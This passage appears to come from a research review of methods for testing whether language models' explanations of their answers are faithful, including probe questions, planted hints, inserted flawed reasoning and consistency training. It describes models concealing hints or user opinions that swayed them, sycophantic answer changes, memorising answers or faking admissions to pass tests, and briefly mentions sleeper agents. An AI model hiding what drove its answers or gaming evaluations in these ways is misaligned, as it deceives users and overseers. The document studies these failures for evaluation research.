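| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The numbers are gains in percentage points. GPT-5-mini's prediction had to match the model's answer exactly, apart from minor differences in formatting.

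The model's reasoning improved predictions the most. Quoting one influential sentence helped more than the justification the model gave afterward. The rewritten evidence, though more fluent, helped much less than the quoted sentence.

Mayne and colleagues found, though, that the Qwen 3 models' finished explanations helped readers more than the full step-by-step reasoning did. The reasoning was about five times as long, so readers may have had trouble finding the important parts.

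One example suggests why reasoning helped so much with the Wikipedia passages. The new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the model's reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. With the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact is about the passage, so it would help predict the answer of any model that reads carefully.

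The researchers used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. They take the gap as a sign that the reasoning also contains some information specific to Llama.

The gap looks smaller when explanations are compared on how well they help predict the same model's answers. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning improved predictions of their answers by an average of 20.3 points, only about 2 points more than Llama's reasoning did. Llama's reasoning therefore provided about 90% of the benefit, much like the swapped explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study.

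#### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, help predict its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of them did better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

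The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For one tool, a language model found an explicit statement of the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where the feature did cause the behaviour. The readers had to work out the connection themselves, and when the tools' output changed their predictions, it misled them about as often as it helped.

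### Training models to give more predictive reasoning

Researchers can also use a reader's predictions to train the model that writes the explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answer to a related question. The training has four main steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it, then answers a related question.
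2. A reader, which is another language model, sees the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the second answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the reader gets it right.
4. The model trains to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid the reasoning that didn't.

Hase and Potts also had the reader predict from the original answer alone, and gave more weight in training to reasoning that changed whether the reader was right.

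They trained models separately on two types of question. In the first type, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the related question is the same without the cue. In the second, a language model writes the related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about something else. They kept only questions where the model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so that the reader couldn't succeed by giving its own answer.

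#### Large gains on cues

In one question with a cue, the user asks whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut after he had said he was saving it, and adds, "I think the answer is no". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training. Before training, it reasoned that the act was minor and never gave the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that most people would say yes but that it would change its answer to match the user's. From this second explanation, a reader could predict that the model would say yes without the cue.

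Hase and Potts measured how well readers detected the influence of a cue by combining two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of one set of exam questions, so a reader who always said the cue had no effect would be right 65% of the time but would score zero by this formula.

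Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI sentence pairs, readers detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged less than 3% of the rest.

#### Small gains on related questions

Gains on the second type of question were much smaller, around 2 points of accuracy, and some of them did not come from the explanations. On SNLI, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on one set of ethics questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. But on another set of ethics questions and on law questions, readers who did not see the reasoning also improved, because the model had become easier to predict from its original answers. Training brought no improvement on a general set of exam questions.

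#### What carried over to new questions

The effect on cues extended to ones the models hadn't trained on, where a large Qwen 3 model's score rose from 35% to 70%. It also extended to other datasets, where a smaller OpenAI model improved by 28 to 47 points. But scores improved little on cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The Qwen model's score on these rose from 53% to 57%.

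Training on one type of question also didn't help with the other. A model that learned to admit following a professor's opinion didn't become easier to predict when a question's wording changed from "most" to "least". Karvonen and colleagues cite the gap between the two sets of results as evidence that tests with planted cues may exaggerate how well a method works in general.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success in the other direction, when they trained models on experiments with varied, mostly real conversations. The models got better at predicting whether removing a planted cue would change their answer, but they only had to answer yes or no. When the researchers trained models to write explanations instead, the results were weaker and mixed.

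### Comparing the gain for each kind of question

None of these studies measured the gain separately for rephrase, counterfactual and similar-reasoning questions. Mayne and colleagues' pairs are most like similar-reasoning questions that apply the same reasoning to a new person and supply the new facts. The answer may or may not change within a pair, whereas in the three-way scheme this is fixed in advance for rephrases and counterfactuals. Hase and Potts's second type of question mixes several kinds, since changing "most" to "least" may reverse the answer and changing the subject may not.

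An evaluator could run the comparison by kind as follows. The model answers and explains an original question, then answers all three kinds of probe question in fresh conversations. Readers see the original question and answer and predict the model's answer to each probe, first without the explanation and then with it. Different readers should make the two sets of predictions if they are people, because seeing a question twice may change their answer. The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

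| Kind of question | Right without explanation | Right with it | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| Counterfactual | 88% | 91% | 3 | 25% |
| Similar-reasoning | 65% | 79% | 14 | 40% |
| All, in equal numbers | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5.7 | 33% |

Without the explanation, readers would probably do well on rephrases by copying the original answer and on counterfactuals by reversing it, which would leave little for the explanation to add. The overall NSG of 33% therefore depends mainly on similar-reasoning questions, which account for about two-thirds of the errors readers made without the explanation. The overall figure doesn't show that the explanation helped with all three kinds of question.

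NSG for rephrases would also be very unstable. With 500 rephrases and a starting accuracy of 95%, readers would make only 25 mistakes, so getting five more right would raise NSG by 20 points. Reporting how many predictions became right and how many became wrong would be better.

Random variation also matters most for rephrases. If the model changes its answer 5% of the time when asked the identical question twice, readers who predict about 95% of its rephrased answers correctly may already be doing as well as possible. An evaluator can measure this random variation by repeating the original question word for word. If the model changes its answer more often when the question is reworded, the wording causes the extra changes, and a good explanation might help readers predict them.

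For similar-reasoning questions, the most useful comparison to add would be an explanation from another model that gave the same original answer. If readers correctly predicted 65% of the model's answers with no explanation, 78% with the other model's explanation and 79% with the model's own, nearly all of the gain would come from information about the subject matter.

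## Why passing or failing does not settle faithfulness

A model's explanation can predict its answers to all three kinds of probe question without accurately describing how the model reached any of them. An accurate explanation can also predict those answers badly.

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models both answer that the Moscow Kremlin can fit inside Disney Land, because the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disney Land covers 85. One model compares the areas. The other repeats an answer and explanation that it memorised when it saw the question in its training data. It has also memorised the answers to the evaluator's probe questions. Both models therefore answer yes to a rephrase, no when asked whether the Kremlin is bigger, and yes when asked whether Disney Land covers more than 80 acres.

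The explanation is faithful for the model that compares the areas and unfaithful for the one that remembers. But any score based on the models' explanations and answers, including simulation precision and NSG, will be the same for both. Memorising is a realistic worry with StrategyQA, because its questions, answers and supporting facts have been public since 2021.

Changing the facts in a question makes it harder to pass by memorising. A model that only recalls memorised answers would have none for "If the Kremlin took up 95 acres, could it fit inside Disney Land?" But a model that compares only the first digits would get this right, since 9 is more than 8, and would get the original question right too. It would have trouble only when the first digits matched, as with 83 and 85 acres. An evaluator who suspects this shortcut can write a question to catch it, but can't do so for shortcuts nobody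 has thought of.

### A suggestion that the explanation leaves out

Suppose a user asks, "Is Lake Baikal bigger than Lake Victoria?" and adds, "I think Baikal is bigger." Victoria covers about twice the area, but Baikal holds much more water, so the answer depends on what "bigger" means. The model normally compares the lakes by area and says no. The user's remark makes it compare them by volume, so it says yes and explains that Baikal holds more water, without mentioning the remark.

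| Question | Answer with the remark | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Is Lake Baikal bigger than Lake Victoria? | Yes | No |
| Rephrase: Is Lake Baikal larger than Lake Victoria? | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual: Is Lake Baikal smaller than Lake Victoria? | No | Yes |
| Similar-reasoning: Is Lake Baikal bigger than Lake Superior? | Yes | No |

(Lake Superior also covers more area than Baikal and holds less water.)

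The explanation about volume predicts every answer the model gives when the remark is present, so an evaluator who leaves the remark in place will find nothing wrong. If the evaluator asks the probe questions in a fresh conversation without the remark, all three answers contradict the explanation, but the new wording could be the cause. The clearest test is to repeat the original question word for word without the remark.

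The explanation is incomplete rather than simply false. Baikal does hold more water, and the model may have relied on that fact, but the explanation leaves out why the model judged by volume.

### When a true explanation fails

Suppose a model actually compares the areas when it answers the Kremlin question, so its explanation is faithful. It could still give an unexpected answer to a probe question because it lacks a fact about the new case, misreads the wording, or varies its answers by chance. It might also reason differently on the probe question. For example, when asked whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disney Land, it might associate "Kremlin" with a vast fortress and answer without comparing the areas.

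None of these would make the model's explanation of its original answer false, because the explanation is a claim about how the model reached that answer, and the probe question produces a separate answer.

A failure is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness if the explanation states a general rule that clearly covers the new question. If a model cites a principle against taking action and then swerves in the self-driving car dilemma, missing knowledge or confusing wording can't easily explain the inconsistency. Even so, the model might have relied on the principle for its first answer and on something else for its second.

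| Kind of question | Result | What it might show about the explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Pass | The stated reason doesn't depend on the exact wording | The model remembers the answer, or an unmentioned influence is still present |
| Rephrase | Fail | The original wording affected the answer and the explanation left this out | The rewording changed the meaning, or the answer varies by chance |
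| Counterfactual | Pass | The model used the stated relation | The model remembers both answers, or reverses the first |
| Counterfactual | Fail | The model didn't use the stated relation | The model misread a negative, leans towards yes, or faced a question that isn't a true opposite |
| Similar-reasoning | Pass | The model used the stated fact or method | Most models would give this answer whatever their reasoning |
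| Similar-reasoning | Fail | The stated fact or method played no part | The model lacks a fact about the new case, or uses another method for it |

How much a result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often faithful and unfaithful explanations pass. Suppose that half of all explanations are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful ones pass a probe question, compared with 70% of the unfaithful ones (these figures are made up). The probability that an explanation is faithful, given that it passes, is

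(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%

After a failure, the probability is 25%. Passing one question of each kind would raise it to 68% if the three results were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has memorised one answer may well have memorised the others.

Nobody knows how often faithful and unfaithful explanations pass these tests. To measure this, researchers would need a set of explanations they already knew to be faithful or unfaithful.

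### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. Researchers usually change a model's input and check whether its answers and explanations still fit together. They don't compare the explanation with the model's internal processing. A model could use different internal processes to answer and to explain, and still give answers and explanations that fit together. An extreme case is a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.

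When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of these tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test. The tests can't all be good measures of a single quality, although they might measure different parts of it.

They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The example of the model that remembers its answers supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is too strong for probe questions, because a model can explain one answer faithfully and reason differently about the next.

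Mayne and colleagues assume that people want explanations mainly to learn how a model behaves on inputs like the one explained. Researchers already build tools such as LIME for this purpose, fitting a simple model to match a complicated one on nearby inputs. Mayne and colleagues also object to tests that look for reasoning errors or weakness to misleading prompts, because such failures become rarer as models improve and leave the tests with less to measure. They call this the vanishing signal problem.

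The best reply to the self-consistency objection is that users may not care how a model works inside if its explanations reliably predict what it will do. If two models gave the same answers to every question anyone would ever ask, it wouldn't matter to users that one compared areas and the other recalled memorized answers.

The best answer to that is that evaluators ask only a small sample of the possible questions. The model that remembers may fail on a building that its training data didn't cover, and the suggestible model may change its answer whenever a user expresses an opinion. A high NSG is good evidence that an explanation helps people predict cases like those in the test, but much weaker evidence that it gives the real cause of the answer. Mayne and colleagues go too far in describing explanations with an NSG of 100% as perfectly faithful, since the model that remembers could also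 score 100%.

Other researchers do use self-consistency to measure faithfulness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) assumes that a model shouldn't be able to make the same prediction without the words it names as important. But suppose a model calls a film review positive because of the word "superb", and says so, and the review also contains "moving". Without "superb", the model might use "moving" and give the same verdict. It would then fail the test even though its explanation was true.

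#### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't need probe questions. It hides different parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then checks how similar the two sets of contributions are. They present it as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's processing.

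*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) makes a similar comparison using activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal activations with those from another run and see how the output changes. By this measure, explanations tended to be more faithful in models that had alignment training.

Both methods could miss the problem in the lake example. The user's remark led the model both to answer yes and to write about volume, so the answer and the explanation might look consistent even though the explanation never mentions the remark.

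### Planting a hint

Researchers can be more certain of one cause of a model's answer if they add it themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the correct option was always A. If a hint changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues also added hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Both teams found that models' reasoning often left out hints that had changed their answers.

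Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the test with a simple calculation. A model correctly works out that 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 6, but when the user suggests that the answer is 3, it writes "3! = 3" and agrees. They object to the test because a model may not recognise what influenced it, in which case we shouldn't expect it to mention the influence. This is a fair reason not to call the model dishonest, but its explanation would still leave out a cause of its answer.

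Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may just be incomplete. Any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model, so they want to distinguish leaving something out from misdescribing the process.

They tested three small open models on StrategyQA and two other datasets, with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the hint test, whatever the model, dataset or hint. They then applied four other methods to see whether the reasoning still had a role in the answer:

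| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaced the reasoning with "..." | The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% |
| Unlearning | Trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time | For the smallest model, the answer changed for at least half of the explanations they could test |
| Repeated sampling | Generated many explanations and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint | Close to 90% for Gemma with the professor hint, but under 50% for the two Llama models |
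| Causal mediation | Moved the reasoning written with the hint to the question without it | With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely for every model and dataset |

The first two methods show that some of the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it gave the real reasons, since a misleading argument can also affect a model's answer.

The results from repeated sampling are easy to misread. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

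1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%

A user normally sees one explanation, which would leave out the hint seven times out of eight. The chance of at least one mention can't fall as more explanations are sampled, so a rise alone doesn't show whether the explanations were incomplete or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that they were incomplete. They also point out that the metadata and black-square hints produced almost no rise in the small models, which would happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints, whatever the reason.

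Causal mediation separates the hint's direct influence from the influence that passes through the written reasoning. The second part is called the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the original reasoning)

A positive result means that the reasoning wasn't just a justification the model added after settling on its answer. In the lake example, the paragraph about volume might make the model say yes even without the user's remark. But a reader still wouldn't know that the remark had led to that paragraph. If we want to know what influenced the model, an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one.

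Zaman and Srivastava's method of identifying mentions of the hint also has a problem. The language model they used as a judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the annotated explanations mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the annotations about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on explanations that didn't contain the hint's words at all, and their conclusions didn't change.

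A hint test should also include a control with an irrelevant remark. On a yes/no question, a model that changes its answer always switches to the hinted one, even if it was only reacting to the presence of extra text. Since the researcher chooses the hint, an explanation that mentions the hint may still omit influences that nobody planted.

### Changing the reasoning itself

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put flawed reasoning into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the flawed reasoning, and GPT-5 checked that it was believable and led to a particular wrong answer.

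A model has to meet two conditions to count as faithful:

1. **Consistency.** Its reasoning, any explanation and its answer must all support the same conclusion, unless the model identifies a specific reason for changing its mind. This applies both with and without the inserted reasoning.
2. **Causal influence.** The inserted reasoning must change the conclusion of either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

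For the Kremlin question, the inserted text might be "The Kremlin covers 168 acres, which is more than Disney Land's 85." This made-up table applies the published definitions to a model that originally answered yes and gave consistent reasoning:

| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the figure and answers no | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Uses 68 acres without comment and answers yes | No | No | Unfaithful |
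| Accepts the figure, concludes that the Kremlin won't fit, then answers yes without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out that 168 is wrong and answers yes | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row shows a flaw in the measure, because the easiest way to score well is to follow bad reasoning. A model that openly corrects the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer has been honest about what it did, but it fails because its conclusion didn't change.

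Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and found that 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The most common problem was inconsistency after the researchers inserted flawed reasoning, so open corrections probably don't account for most of the failures. Models often went back to the right answer without acknowledging the mistake.

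The average faithfulness score was 24.2% on code, 28.1% on mathematics and 70.2% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics problems force models to fix errors, while a legal question may have several defensible lines of argument. After controlling for the model and the task, they found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning also seemed to lower the scores, from 60.1% to 46.3% for one model and from 61.4% to 50.9% for another. The rewards mostly depend on the format and the final answer, so a model may learn to reach the right answer without keeping its reasoning coherent. But a model that got better at recovering from mistakes would also score lower, even if it explained its reasoning as well as before.

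Altering the reasoning also creates an artificial situation. A model that ignores an inserted mistake in its chain of thought without mentioning it may still follow its own reasoning when that reasoning is left unaltered. Han and colleagues call their measure a behavioural proxy because it relies only on the text the model produces.

### Testing the tests

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create explanations whose faithfulness was known in advance. They edited a model's knowledge, then paired an explanation that fitted the edited model with one that didn't.

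Suppose researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If asked whether the tower is in Italy, the model would answer yes. The faithful explanation would be "The tower is in Rome, which is in Italy", and an unfaithful one would be "The tower is in Milan, which is in Italy". Both are factually wrong and support the model's answer, so a test can't identify the faithful one by checking whether an explanation is true or supports the answer.

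A good test of faithfulness should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. The share of pairs in which it does so is called the test's diagnosticity, and guessing would give 50%. Zaman and Srivastava tried several tests on two models and four tasks, and none beat 50% in every case. The results also depended heavily on the model. On fact-checking, the filler-token test scored the faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs for a Qwen model but only 28% for a Gemma model.

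The test based on simulatability, which gave only yes/no results, scored the faithful explanation higher in fewer than 8% of pairs, probably because it usually gave both explanations the same result and a tie doesn't count as a success. Graded scores worked much better than yes/no ones for the four tests where the researchers compared them. Probe questions might therefore be more informative if evaluators recorded how the probability of each answer changed, as well as whether the model gave the expected answer.

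This method makes an explanation faithful "by construction" only if the edit worked. To check, the researchers measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the text of the supposedly faithful explanation. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogy task. Another limitation is that the main experiments used explanations written for the purpose instead of the models' own.

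More importantly, the edits changed the facts stored in a model but not its way of reasoning. A test that can detect whether a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome or Milan might still not detect whether the model compared two areas or recalled the result.

### Training a model to pass

Once developers know that a model fails a test, they can train it to pass. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models for self-consistency in general. Developers usually judge each answer separately, but some faults appear only when they compare answers. For example, a model that agrees with a user may seem reasonable until it also agrees with another user who holds the opposite view.

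Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for groups of related answers:

score = 0 if the answers have the required relation, −1 if they don't

Like CheckList's invariance tests, this score doesn't depend on the correct answers. That would save developers a lot of labelling, but a model could get full marks on rephrases by answering yes to everything, because the answers only have to match. This is why Pres and colleagues combine the score with ordinary training. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users.

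For explanations, they describe two kinds of training. One changes a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour, and the other changes its behaviour to match its descriptions. The suggestible model in the lake example could learn to pass in several ways:

| What the training changes | Explanation when the user says Baikal is bigger | Answer with the remark | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
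| The explanation | You said Baikal was bigger, so I went by volume | Yes | No |
| The behaviour | Baikal holds more water | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Victoria covers a larger area | No | No |

If training changes only the explanation, users can still sway the model, but they can now find out when they have done so. The old explanation becomes a good guide to the model's answers if training changes only the behaviour, even though the model is no better at describing itself. The test score doesn't show which of these happened, so an evaluator would have to compare the model's answers and explanations before and after training.

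Pres and colleagues expect the two kinds of training to help each other, because well-behaved models should be easier to explain and models that explain themselves well should be easier to control. That may be true, but training can also improve a score by making a model easier to predict from its answers alone, as Hase and Potts found on some datasets.

Training a model to report hints also risks rewarding mentions of hints instead of faithful accounts of what drove the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava point out. A model could learn to write "the professor's opinion influenced me" whenever a professor appears in the question. An evaluator should therefore count false admissions as well as omissions, and test influences that are very different from those used in training.

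If the reward depends only on answers and explanations, it also can't favour a model that compares areas over one that remembers the answers. Memorising the training questions might be the easiest way to earn the reward. Fresh questions would reveal a model that had only memorised, but might not reveal one that had learned to compare first digits.
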